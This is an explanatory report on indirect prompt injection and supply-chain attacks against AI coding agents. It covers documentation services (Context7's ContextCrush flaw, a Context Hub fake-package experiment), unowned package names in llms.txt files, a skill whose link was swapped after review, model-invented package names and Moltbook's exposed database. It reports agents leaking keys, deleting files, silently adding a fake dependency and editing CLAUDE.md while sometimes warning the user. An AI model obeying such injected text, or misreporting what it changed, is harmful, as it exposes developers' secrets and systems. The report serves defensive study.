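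The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots up to five questions about specific reviews. Thirteen repeated details from the reviews, which is 13% of the full sample and 36% of the shops that displayed reviews. This is probably an underestimate, since some chatbots refused to discuss customers and the team did not test other routes, such as guest posts and support forums. The team planted nothing on the live sites for ethical reasons, so the result shows that outsiders' text reached a model, but not that a chatbot would obey an instruction in a review.

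The team separately tested whether models followed injected instructions, using its own installations. Fifteen of the 17 plugins it studied copied outsiders' text, and seven passed retrieved text to the model as system messages, which carry the level of authority normally reserved for the developer. Injected text triggered unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when a plugin broke these boundaries, compared with 0% to 25% when it kept them. Commercial content feeds differ from a shop's chatbot but copy text in much the same way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found few injections in user comments, which suggests that few people were using this route in 2025, at least with familiar wording.

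### From an injection on a page to a victim

Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "now being executed against production AI systems in the wild". Both companies had found hostile text on web pages, but neither identified a production system that had followed it. Forcepoint later called its ten cases "working attacks". The table lists each source's findings on live websites separately from its test results.

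| Source | Injection exists | A model read it | The model obeyed | Someone was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Yes, on 9,676 crawled pages | In tests | In tests, 0.2% to 3.9% of runs, depending on format | Not shown |
| Google | Yes, no count published | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Andrews | Yes, 30 attempts in headers | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
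| Sewani | Yes, ten cases | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Unit 42 | Yes, no total published | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Zscaler | Yes, two campaigns | In tests | In tests, 4 of 26 models paid | Not shown |
| Common Crawl | Yes, four llms.txt files | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ahrefs | Not studied | AI tools fetched some llms.txt files, with no check for injections | Not shown | Not shown |
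| Kaya and colleagues | None planted on live sites | 13 live chatbots repeated ordinary reviews | In tests only | Not shown |

Harm may have occurred even though the last column is empty. Scans of web pages could not detect it, because the evidence would be in agents' activity logs, payment records and victims' reports. A provider could look for it by identifying customers who had received a known injection and asking them to examine what their agents did next. None of these sources reports such a check.

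## Harmful entries in shared documentation services

Documentation services such as Context7 and Context Hub accept entries from many contributors. An attacker can submit an entry for a library that developers ask about, without having to make a web page rank well in the right search. An agent that picks the entry reads it just before writing code. Tests in early 2026 showed that such entries could lead agents to leak passwords, delete files or add a fake package to a project. There are no known attacks on developers through either service.

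### How entries reach an agent

Context7 belongs to Upstash, which runs databases for software developers. Anyone can submit a code repository or a documentation website to it. Context7 extracts the explanations and code samples, uses language models to describe each sample, and stores the result as an entry. Agents connect to it through an MCP server with two tools. One takes a library's name and returns a list of matching entries, and the other returns documentation from the entry the agent has chosen.

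An attacker could try to influence that choice. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) gives the example of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. A search for it returns dozens of entries, including a copy under a personal account that had the same quality score as the original and three more code samples. Upstash recognised that an attacker could use such a copy to get malicious code into projects, so it added a reputation score based on things like the age and followers of the account behind each entry. The copy scored low and the original high, which gave agents a reason to choose the original.

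Context Hub is an open project led by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose newsletter announced it on 6 March 2026, as Downes (2026) noted in *Context Hub*. To explain why agents need it, Ng (2026) wrote in *Context for Coding Agents* that Claude Opus 4.6 used an old interface when asked to write code that calls an OpenAI model, although OpenAI had recommended a newer one for a year. The old interface was more common in Claude's training data.

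Context Hub's entries are Markdown files in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can propose a new file or a change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Agents then fetch the file with a typed command or through an MCP server. They can also attach notes to an entry. These notes stay on the user's computer and reappear the next time the agent fetches the entry. In *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, Ng (2026) hoped that agents would eventually help one another by reporting what they learn, with "strong safeguards for privacy and security". Sharing agents' notes would give outsiders another way to get text in front of an agent.

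### Comparison with package registries

Package registries such as npm and PyPI also let anyone with an account publish under an unused name, and nobody at the registry has to read the code first. Automated scans and user reports catch many malicious packages, but often only after publication.

| | npm and PyPI | Context7 | Context Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone with an account | Anyone who submits a repository or website | Anyone may propose an entry |
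| Who reviews it first | No person has to | A classifier scans the documentation | A maintainer accepts or rejects it |
| Who controls a name | Usually the first publisher to take it | Several entries can have the same title | The maintainers |
| Signs of trust | Downloads, the publisher's name, the project's popularity | Reputation and quality scores, a verified badge | The project's reputation, a label marking an entry as official |

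Context7 works more like a registry than Context Hub does. Upstash, which runs it, also fixes many problems after publication, and by December 2025 it had updated or disabled hundreds of entries because of users' reports. But an impostor on Context7 can use the same title as the original, while on npm it would need a slightly different name. The agent has to tell the two Context7 entries apart by their account names and scores.

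The reputation scores mostly measure popularity and activity. Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7* lists the signals for a repository, including its owner's stars, followers and account age. For a website, the signals include the number of other sites that link to it. The quality score depends more on the text, because language models use the entry to answer typical questions and other models grade the answers. An entry could still support good answers to every question while naming one malicious package.

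Owners can also apply for a verified badge. According to Context7, a repository with at least 250 GitHub stars gets the badge immediately, as does any entry in the top 1% by popularity. Neither route requires a person to read the documentation. Verified entries rank higher in search results, and teams can restrict their agents to them, so the badge affects what agents read as well as what people think of the source.

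On Context Hub, a maintainer must accept each entry, but this protects users only if the maintainer reads it carefully. Ng reported that the collection grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in a week. Even if the team wrote many of these itself, it had little time to check every package name. Mickey Shmueli, a developer who examined the project in March 2026, pointed out in the LAP Blog post *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* that contributors could label their own entries official without proof.

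A malicious entry takes effect only when a model acts on it, whereas a malicious package can run its code as soon as someone installs it. How dangerous an entry is therefore depends on the model, the user's instructions and the agent's permissions.

### The ContextCrush flaw in Context7

Context7 lets library owners write advice for coding agents in a field called Custom Rules. An owner might use it to tell agents to keep passwords out of the code. Researchers at Noma Security found that Context7 delivered these rules unchanged to any agent that requested the library's documentation. They named the flaw ContextCrush.

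Upstash already used a model to scan code samples for injected instructions before storing them, but the rules reached agents without any such filtering. A harmful rule would not have looked out of place, because the field was meant to contain instructions.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes an attack in which someone registers a library with a GitHub account, adds malicious rules to its entry, and waits for developers' agents to request the documentation. The attacker does not need to contact the developers. In Noma's test, an assistant searched for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and deleted files from the computer.

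The attack works only if an agent chooses the attacker's entry. Noma's researchers argued that an attacker could manipulate the popularity and trust scores to make this more likely. The magazine didn't report how often agents chose such an entry or obeyed the rules after reading them, so the test shows the attack was possible but not how many users it would have reached.

Noma told Upstash about the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day, and on 23 February released a fix that cleaned the rules before delivery and added other safeguards. Noma published its findings on 5 March. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

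The flaw received an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 18 August, nearly six months after the fix. NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) gives its severity as medium, at 6.4 out of 10. The security company VulnCheck assigned that score, and NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, had not added its own. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma with discovering the flaw.

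The flaw received a medium score, although it could expose passwords and delete files and Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. VulnCheck recorded no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to other systems, such as developers' computers. The scoring standard gives less weight to harm in other systems than to the same harm in the flawed product. A flaw in a content feed can therefore get a medium score even if it could seriously harm the feed's users.

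Because Context7 delivers the rules from its own service, a fix there could protect all its users at once. However, the CVE entry lists version 2.1.2 and earlier as affected but no fixed version, so it doesn't show whether developers also had to update the software on their computers.

### The Context Hub experiment

Shmueli tested what would happen if a harmful entry got into Context Hub. He wrote two false guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each guide named an invented Python package in its installation commands and code samples. It also included an instruction for the agent to make the package a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of lasting project instructions that Claude Code reads.

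Shmueli ran Claude Code in an isolated container on his own machine. Context Hub's software delivered the guides from the local disk, so he never put them in the public collection. A script reset the project folder before each run and searched the files for the fake package's name afterwards. He checked that the two package names were unused on PyPI, and he did not create the packages.

He tested three Claude models, the small Haiku, the mid-sized Sonnet and the large Opus, at four effort levels, which control how much reasoning a model does. He ran each combination of model, effort level and API (the interface through which a program uses a service) ten times, for a total of 240 runs. The table shows the number out of 40 runs for each model and API.

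| Model and API | Fake package in code or dependency list | Fake package in CLAUDE.md | Warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 (100%) | 35 (88%) | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 (100%) | 36 (90%) | 0 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 (53%) | 23 (58%) | 19 (48%) |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 (35%) | 23 (58%) | 19 (48%) |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 (75%) |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 15 (38%) | 9 (23%) |

Haiku added the fake package in all 80 runs and never warned the user, so a developer who read only its replies would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

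Opus never added the package to the code, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it named the package in CLAUDE.md. Developers usually share this file with the rest of the project, so a colleague's agent could read the altered version and install the package later. Shmueli called this spread to other developers "proven", but his runs ended once Claude had changed the files, so he did not test whether another agent would follow the new rule.

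More reasoning seems to have helped Sonnet, which added the package to the project in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Opus did not show the same improvement with CLAUDE.md. On Stripe, it altered the file in 5 of 20 runs at the lower levels and 10 of 20 at the higher ones, although a difference that size could be due to chance.

Shmueli reported that in some runs Sonnet warned about the package and still added it to the project's dependency list. The published totals can't confirm this, because at every effort level the runs with a warning and the runs with the package in the code add up to ten or fewer, so the two groups may not overlap. The totals do show that Sonnet sometimes warned the user while altering CLAUDE.md. At low effort on Plaid, for example, it changed the file in seven of ten runs and warned in four, so at least one run must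 have included both. Across all the Sonnet tests, at least four runs must have included both, so a warning in the reply doesn't mean the agent left the project's files unchanged.

Opus warned much more often about the Plaid guide than about the Stripe guide. Shmueli suggested that Claude might be more cautious with a less familiar service, and that an extra package might look more plausible for Stripe because so many real packages work with it. The two guides also differed in structure, and he acknowledged that the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

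### Limits of the experiment

The prompts made Claude more likely to use the fake package because they told it to always look up documentation in Context Hub and follow the setup steps it found there. When Claude added the package, it was partly obeying its user, as the models in *Beyond Belief* were. The results show how often Claude departed from these instructions because something in a guide looked wrong. An agent that compared the guide with other sources might do better.

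The prompts were not unrealistic, however. Context Hub's own introduction, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, recommends prompting an agent to use the service and to remember to keep using it. On 6 May, two automated scanners examined a Context Hub skill, a file that teaches agents how to use the service. Both found that it instructed agents to treat the documentation as authoritative. Socket's *context-hub* (2026) rated the skill suspicious, while Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context-hub* (2026) rated it safe. Outside Context Hub, Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports that researchers found coding agents involved in installing a package at several large companies, and that one researcher blamed agents' trust in vendors' documentation.

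A different instruction can produce a very different result. Willison (2026), in *642 posts tagged “security”*, describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant's instructions forbade it to reveal passwords or run commands in response to anything in an email. Nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts. This does not show that the same model would be safe with a false guide, because an assistant can read email without following instructions in it, but a coding agent needs to follow documentation to do its job.

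Shmueli did not report a comparison with a harmless guide that required a real but little-known package. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Opus recognised that the package was fake or was wary of unfamiliar software. The script also relied on exact text matching, which could show that a package's name appeared in CLAUDE.md, but not whether it appeared in a rule to use the package or a note to avoid it. Shmueli described Opus's changes as listing the package as a dependency, which fits the more worrying interpretation, but the counts alone don't establish this.

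The experiment also skipped Context Hub's review, the main obstacle to a real attack, so it shows what agents might do with a harmful entry but not how likely one was to reach them. A maintainer might have noticed an unknown package or asked why a payment guide needed to change CLAUDE.md. Shmueli did not submit the guides because he did not want to put malicious content in a public collection. He observed that maintainers accepted many documentation changes within hours, and that some core members approved their own changes almost immediately. This suggests that review was quick, but not that a stranger's harmful entry would have passed.

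Shmueli also had a commercial reason to look for faults. He disclosed in the report that he develops LAP, a competing tool that produces documentation from official API specifications and accepts no community contributions. His interest could have influenced the choice of prompts and how he presented the findings. It is less likely to have affected the counts, which came from a script, and he said the files and transcripts from each run were available for others to check.

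The results also come from early 2026 models. Shmueli ran the tests between 20 and 23 March but did not give version numbers. Opus was probably Opus 4.6, which Ng had described that month as possibly the best coding model available. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with newer models, so Haiku's 100% can't be taken as the rate for current models. Still, the difference between Haiku and Opus shows that the same entry can lead one model to write a fake package into a project's code while another leaves it out.

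### What has changed since March

Context7 has kept the Custom Rules field. In June 2026, Context7's *Claim Your Library* still offered owners up to 50 rules of 255 characters each. In July, Context7's *Library Owners* described the rules as recommendations that coding agents receive with the documentation. The field's safety therefore depends on how well Context7 sanitizes the rules.

To claim an entry, an owner must place a file with a unique key in the library's repository or on its website. This proves that the owner controls the source, but not that the entry's rules are safe. If the owner later gives up the entry, the settings remain and the next owner inherits them. A new owner who does not check the rules could keep delivering the previous owner's harmful advice.

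Context7 has also changed how it describes its screening. In May, its *Prompt Injection Detection* described two stages of checks for injected instructions and said that malware pattern detection was coming soon. By June, its *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* included the malware checks and said that the system "ensures" the documentation is safe. The November version said only that screening "helps keep" it safe, which is more realistic because no classifier catches everything. Neither the June nor the November version mentions Custom Rules or gives a detection rate, so users can't judge from them how thorough the February fix was.

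There is less evidence of change at Context Hub. According to Shmueli, someone filed a detailed vulnerability report on 12 March, more than a week before his tests. The project assigned it to a core team member, who had not publicly acknowledged it when Shmueli wrote. Three proposed security improvements, including a check for altered entries, were also waiting for review. Shmueli therefore decided not to submit his findings as a proposed change.

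Shmueli also wrote that Context Hub had no security policy and no documented way to report a vulnerability. This appears to be wrong, or at least out of date, because Ecosyste.ms listed a security policy file in the project's repository on 20 March, the first day of his tests. The listing doesn't show what the file contained or whether anyone was answering reports. The maintainers do not appear to have responded publicly to the experiment or announced a fix.

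## Names nobody owns and links that change after review

A page can be accurate when someone writes it and still lead an agent to install malware later. An installation command usually contains only a package's name, and the installer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name when the command runs. Links work the same way. Whoever gains control of the name, or of the page behind the link, can change what the agent gets without editing the text the agent read.

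### Dependency confusion

Developers faced a version of this problem before coding agents existed. Many companies write internal packages and keep them in a private registry. In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed in *Dependency Confusion* that an outsider could publish a public package with the same name as a private one and get a company's systems to install it instead.

The idea came from a file in a public PayPal project. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), a summary of Birsan's article, explains that the file listed some packages that weren't in the public npm registry because PayPal kept them in its own. Birsan wondered which one an installer would download if both registries had a package with the same name.

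When a private and a public package had the same name, the installer often chose the one with the higher version number, and an outsider can give a package any version number. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes this attack for users of PHP, a programming language. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, pointed out that when a company used a particular setting to add a second registry, pip, the usual installer for Python packages, searched both the private and public registries and installed the highest version it found.

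Birsan got code running at 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix, Tesla and Uber, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). Hasnain (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, quotes Birsan on the causes, which ranged from one-off mistakes on developers' own machines to misconfigured build servers and entire development pipelines that were vulnerable.

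Microsoft warned developers about the problem, as WinBuzzer (2021) reported, and Packagist published advice for PHP projects. There was no single fix, and organisations repaired their own repositories and builds one at a time, as CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* records. With pip, for example, they could replace the setting that adds a registry with one that specifies the only registry to use. npm also lets an organisation publish packages under a scope, a prefix that outsiders cannot use.

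### Unregistered names in company documentation

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli security startup, reported a related problem in the files companies publish for agents. They looked for unowned references, which are package or domain names that documentation points to but nobody has registered. According to Schneier, they searched 6,214 active domains run by large technology firms, defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies. On 120 of the sites, an llms.txt or llms-full.txt file contained at least one unowned reference.

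The packages were missing from six registries, including npm and PyPI. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* adds that the domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. Anyone could have claimed them.

The team registered a handful of the package names and published harmless packages under them. When a computer installed one, the package sent the team's server the names of the programs that had started the installation. Reports came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour and later from a few dozen other places, including startups and more Fortune 500 companies. The programs included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

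Accounts of the study differ on some numbers. Schneier and *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (TechRadar) both report that the team found 8,265 files, while Tom's Hardware reports 8,565. Only one digit differs, so one of the totals is probably a typing error. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 installation commands, and Tom's Hardware counts 237 references. Both could be right, since a reference to a domain need not be an installation command.

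The times are easier to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reports that the first response took four minutes. The fullest account is 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, which adds that this response came from a Fortune 500 company and that a second company responded within the hour.

By any of these figures, about 2% of the domains had an unowned reference. Injections seem much rarer in such files, judging by the four that Common Crawl confirmed, but the samples are very different. Hertz's team chose large companies, many of which publish software manuals, while Common Crawl sampled the web at large.

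The responses are good evidence that agents installed the packages, but weaker evidence that llms.txt files led them to do it. An agent could have found the same command on an ordinary documentation page, or a developer could have pasted it in. Ahrefs found that 97% of llms.txt files went unread in a month, though a few readers would be enough to produce the responses. Some quick responses could have come from security companies, which install new packages automatically to examine them. This is less likely where the report named a coding agent. Outsiders can't check the Fortune 500 identifications, because the team withheld the names while the companies fixed the problem.

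The team also ran its own tests with five setups of leading models and two command-line agents. In some of these tests, 三村 reports, the task gave only the vendor's name, and the agent found the official documentation by itself and installed the package. This is evidence that agents can go from reading documentation to installing a package, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary work.

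### How an honest document becomes dangerous

This can happen without anyone planting an instruction. Heaton lists ordinary ways for a name to end up without an owner: a project changes its name but leaves the old one in its manual, someone mistypes a command, or a writer drafts documentation with AI and misses a name that the model made up. In remarks that a reader posted under Schneier's article, Hertz contrasted this with prompt injection, because the text can be harmless when a company publishes it and become dangerous only when someone else claims the name.

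Heaton argues that these mistakes used to do no harm because a developer whose installation failed would look for the right package. That is true only while the name is unregistered, when an agent would get an error too. Once a stranger registers the name, the command works for both people and agents. The difference with agents is that more commands run without anyone looking closely at them, whereas a person typing an unfamiliar name might question it.

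Many defences would miss this problem. A filter for injected instructions would find nothing in a normal installation command. Monitoring the file for changes helps against tampering, but an unowned reference can become dangerous through a change at the registry while the file itself stays unchanged. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) reported that none of the 110 hosting-industry domains it found serving an llms.txt file had a control that would detect an edit.

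The team also found a case in which a stranger had already published malware. Clerk, which provides login systems for websites, included a command for one of its tools in its documentation for agents. The command had a different name from the package containing it, and the stranger had registered a package under the command's name on npm. When installed, the stranger's package sent information about the computer to an outside server.

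The command used npx, which first looks for a tool on the developer's computer. If the tool is missing, npx can download a package of that name from npm and run it. A developer who had installed Clerk's package would get the right tool, but an agent without it could get the stranger's. Clerk has since changed the documentation to name its own package. Someone did publish malware under the original name, but the case doesn't show that it reached any of Clerk's customers.

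### Where the comparison with dependency confusion holds

Both problems arise because a name refers to something different in a public registry than the person who wrote it intended. The first person to request an unused name gets it, so an attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's systems or the supplier's. In both cases, the installer runs a stranger's code with the permissions of whoever started the installer.

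The Clerk case is especially close to Birsan's because a genuine tool existed and the result depended on where the installer looked. In dependency confusion, the installer has two packages to choose from and picks the wrong one, so a company can fix the problem by changing how the installer selects packages. Most unowned references involve only one package. The installer fetches exactly the package named in the command, and changing registry settings can't give the supplier ownership of that name.

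A company open to dependency confusion can also repair its own build system, whereas an unowned reference is a mistake in the supplier's documentation that harms customers, who may not know that the supplier has an llms.txt file. Attackers have less to discover, too, because documentation is public and anyone can compare it with a registry, while Birsan needed names that companies had meant to keep private. Suppliers can run the same comparison before an attacker does.

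### An approved skill with a link that changed

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested what happens when a link changes after review. It created a skill, a bundle of instructions that an agent loads and follows with roughly the authority of a user's request. According to The Hacker News, AIR advertised the skill as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and aimed it at people without technical training.

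AIR submitted the skill to a public GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so anyone judging the skill by the collection's stars would have thought it was popular. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill's only setup instruction was to follow the documentation at a link whose domain AIR controlled. The link initially led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

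AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed this, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace for approved skills, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look unsafe. The method is more credible than the number. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and that criminals had used outside links in this way for months.

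Programmers call this flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The scanners checked the skill's files, but the agents later followed a linked page outside those files. Accepting only the approved version of the skill would not have helped, because that version contained the link. For this reason, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages.

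Following the link would not have been enough either, because the scanners would have found Google's genuine instructions. Checking who owned the domain would have been more useful. AIR controlled the domain from the start, so a reviewer who compared it with Google's address for Stitch could have rejected the skill before the page contained anything harmful.

Repeated scans can shorten the time an attacker has. If a marketplace checks every link once a day, a harmful page may still be available for most of a day, and a site that recognises the scanner can keep showing it the clean version. The marketplace can avoid both problems by copying the documentation into the skill and telling agents to use only the copy, though someone then has to keep the copy up to date.

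Package names have the same gap. A company might review its documentation while a name is unregistered, see the installation fail and treat it as a minor mistake. Someone can register the name the next day, and the documentation would not show that the command had become dangerous.

### Package names that models invent

Models can also produce unregistered names without reading any documentation. A model asked for code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it, an attack called slopsquatting.

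The best recent measurements come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026, Churilov gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each, which they answered without looking anything up. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods on two occasions at least 12 hours apart.

| Model | Invented names, Python | Invented names, JavaScript | Invented names, both | Answers with at least one |
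|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The first three percentage columns give the share of all package mentions that were invented. GPT-5.4-mini does best in the last column partly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

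In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions and found that commercial models invented packages at an average rate of 5.2%, and open models at 21.7%. Churilov's one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is now level with the commercial models. The lowest rate has hardly changed, at 3.59% for the best 2024 model and 3.63% for Churilov's best. These results don't show how often the stronger models released since April invent packages.

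All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 differed by one character from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned some of the invented names from tutorials and manuals that call a package by an informal name. If so, careless documentation can lead an agent to install the wrong package even when the agent never reads it.

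Few of the invented names seem to have been registered. Of 2,282 that did not exist when a model produced them, 25 (about 1%) had been registered by November. At least one of these contained malware, but defenders and researchers register names too, so the others are not necessarily attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov's list of the invented names that all five models shared was public from 30 April to 7 November because of a mistake in the project's repository. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. About 1% of the published names gained an owner in that time, the same as for the unpublished ones. The comparison could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%, so it does not rule out a smaller one.

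If about 4.5% of package mentions are invented and someone registers 1.1% of the invented names within six months, about 1 mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package. Most of those packages would contain no known malware. This rough estimate assumes that people register common and rare invented names equally often, but an attacker would prefer names that models repeat.

Churilov's rates also leave out made-up names that somebody had already registered, because the study counted those as real packages. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages that someone had published to occupy the name. These packages are more dangerous than missing ones because the installation succeeds.

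### Web domains that models invent

Models also invent web addresses. For *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, Unit 42 gave two small models from 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands. The models produced 2.1 million web addresses, of which more than 13,000 (about 0.6%) were confirmed as malicious. The answers also included roughly 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered.

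In normal use, such as when someone asks for a bank's website, models would probably invent domains less often than in these tests. Unit 42 designed the prompts to draw out false addresses, for instance by building on a false premise, and ran some tests at a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often.

Unit 42 also watched for registrations of the invented domains and found that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after its system had predicted them. In one case, an attacker used an AI coding assistant to build a fake login site on a domain that the system had flagged 23 days earlier. The predictions can therefore help defenders, but the attacker may not have got the domain from a model, because people who run fake websites also choose names that sound right for a brand.

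An agent can make fewer of these errors by looking up a package's name in current documentation instead of recalling it, but it then depends on the documentation being right. Heaton observes that developers can learn to treat a model's suggestion as an unchecked draft, but have good reasons to trust a supplier's own website. A content feed can therefore reduce the number of names that models invent while exposing agents to more of the unowned names in documentation.

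### What owners, registries and agents can check

A company can find unowned references in its own documentation more easily than anyone else can. Heaton recommends that a company read its llms.txt files and confirm that every package and domain still exists and belongs to the company or the supplier it intended. Checking only that the name exists would have missed the problem in the Clerk case, where the name existed on npm but the wrong person owned it.

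Correcting the page may not take the old command out of circulation, because search providers keep stored copies and models may have learned the name during training. If the name is still free, the safest response is to correct the documentation and register the name with an empty package. One of the 25 registrations in Churilov's study appears to have been a reservation of this kind. Similarly, a company that stops using a domain can keep paying for it as long as old manuals point there.

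Registries can keep dangerous names out of use. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats some different spellings as the same name. Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 invented names, and the team replied that these rules still left 41 open to registration. npm sometimes replaces malware it has removed with a placeholder, so another attacker can't take the name. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names Churilov reported.

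A registry can't reserve every plausible name. Doing so would block many honest projects, and new models would invent other names. The registry could give priority to names that several models invent or that well-known companies' manuals mention, but it has to learn about them first, and Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. Lists of names to reserve need careful handling because attackers could use them just as easily.

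The last chance to catch a wrong name is just before installation. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as a model writes them, so that the model cannot produce names that don't exist. This would prevent most of the errors that Churilov counted, but a stranger's package passes an existence check as soon as the stranger publishes it. An agent also needs to check the owner, for instance by checking whether the same account published the supplier's other packages. A link from the package's page to the supplier's website proves little, because whoever publishes the package can add one.

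Heaton advises developers to require approval before an agent installs anything, and to check a new package's age, downloads and earlier releases. Approval works only if the person examines the name, and Hertz said in an interview quoted by Schneier that the people supervising agents don't question suppliers' documentation either. An approval request would be more useful if the harness displayed the package's age and publisher next to the command. A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have stopped the installation that came four minutes after Hertz's team published its package. But an attacker could get around the rule by waiting, and AIR's borrowed stars show that popularity is easy to misjudge.

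The Hacker News recommends checking skills and other approved instructions, along with the pages they link to, and checking again whenever something changes. An organisation can also supply skills from a single source it controls, but this protects its agents only if the linked documentation is stored there too. Otherwise, the agents will still follow pages that someone else can edit.

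## When the operator of a feed is compromised or dishonest

Whoever controls a feed, whether the owner or an intruder, decides what every subscriber receives and can change all of it at once. By contrast, an attacker who plants a false tutorial still has to get a search service to rank it highly, and one who submits a bad documentation entry needs agents to choose it over the genuine one.

The customer's usual checks do little to detect a compromised or dishonest operator. The agent still connects to the right address over an encrypted connection, and the reply still comes from the company the customer chose. Comparing the passages in a search result doesn't help much either, because the operator supplied them all. The publishers' own pages can remain unaltered, so a person who follows a citation would find nothing wrong. The operator can also see each query and the account behind it, so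 it could send altered text to one customer and leave everyone else's alone.

### Moltbook's open database

In early 2026 the operator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database open to the internet. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works on the user's own computer and can read files and run commands. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joined. Its owner sent it a link to a file on Moltbook's website, which told the agent to install more instructions and schedule a recurring task. About every four hours, the agent would fetch another file from the site and follow the instructions in it. Willison, writing on 30 January, hoped that the site's owner would never turn on its users and that the site would never be compromised.

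Agents therefore received two kinds of text from Moltbook. Any participant could write posts, but only the operator was supposed to change the instruction file.

A day later, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes they found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so the key gave full access to it. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let its holder act as one agent. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI's services. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

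Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. The first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records, but outsiders could still change posts. Wiz confirmed this by rewriting an existing post, and Moltbook blocked such changes 13 minutes after Wiz discovered the problem.

| Action | Possible while the database was open? | Did it happen? |
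|---|---|---|
| Reading tokens, addresses and messages | Yes, without logging in | Wiz did, and later deleted the data |
| Rewriting posts | Yes | Wiz rewrote a post as a test |
| Posting as someone else's agent | Yes, with that agent's token | No known case |
| Getting agents to obey a rewritten post | Only if the agents chose to obey | No known case |
| Changing the operator's instruction file | Wiz did not report being able to | No known case |

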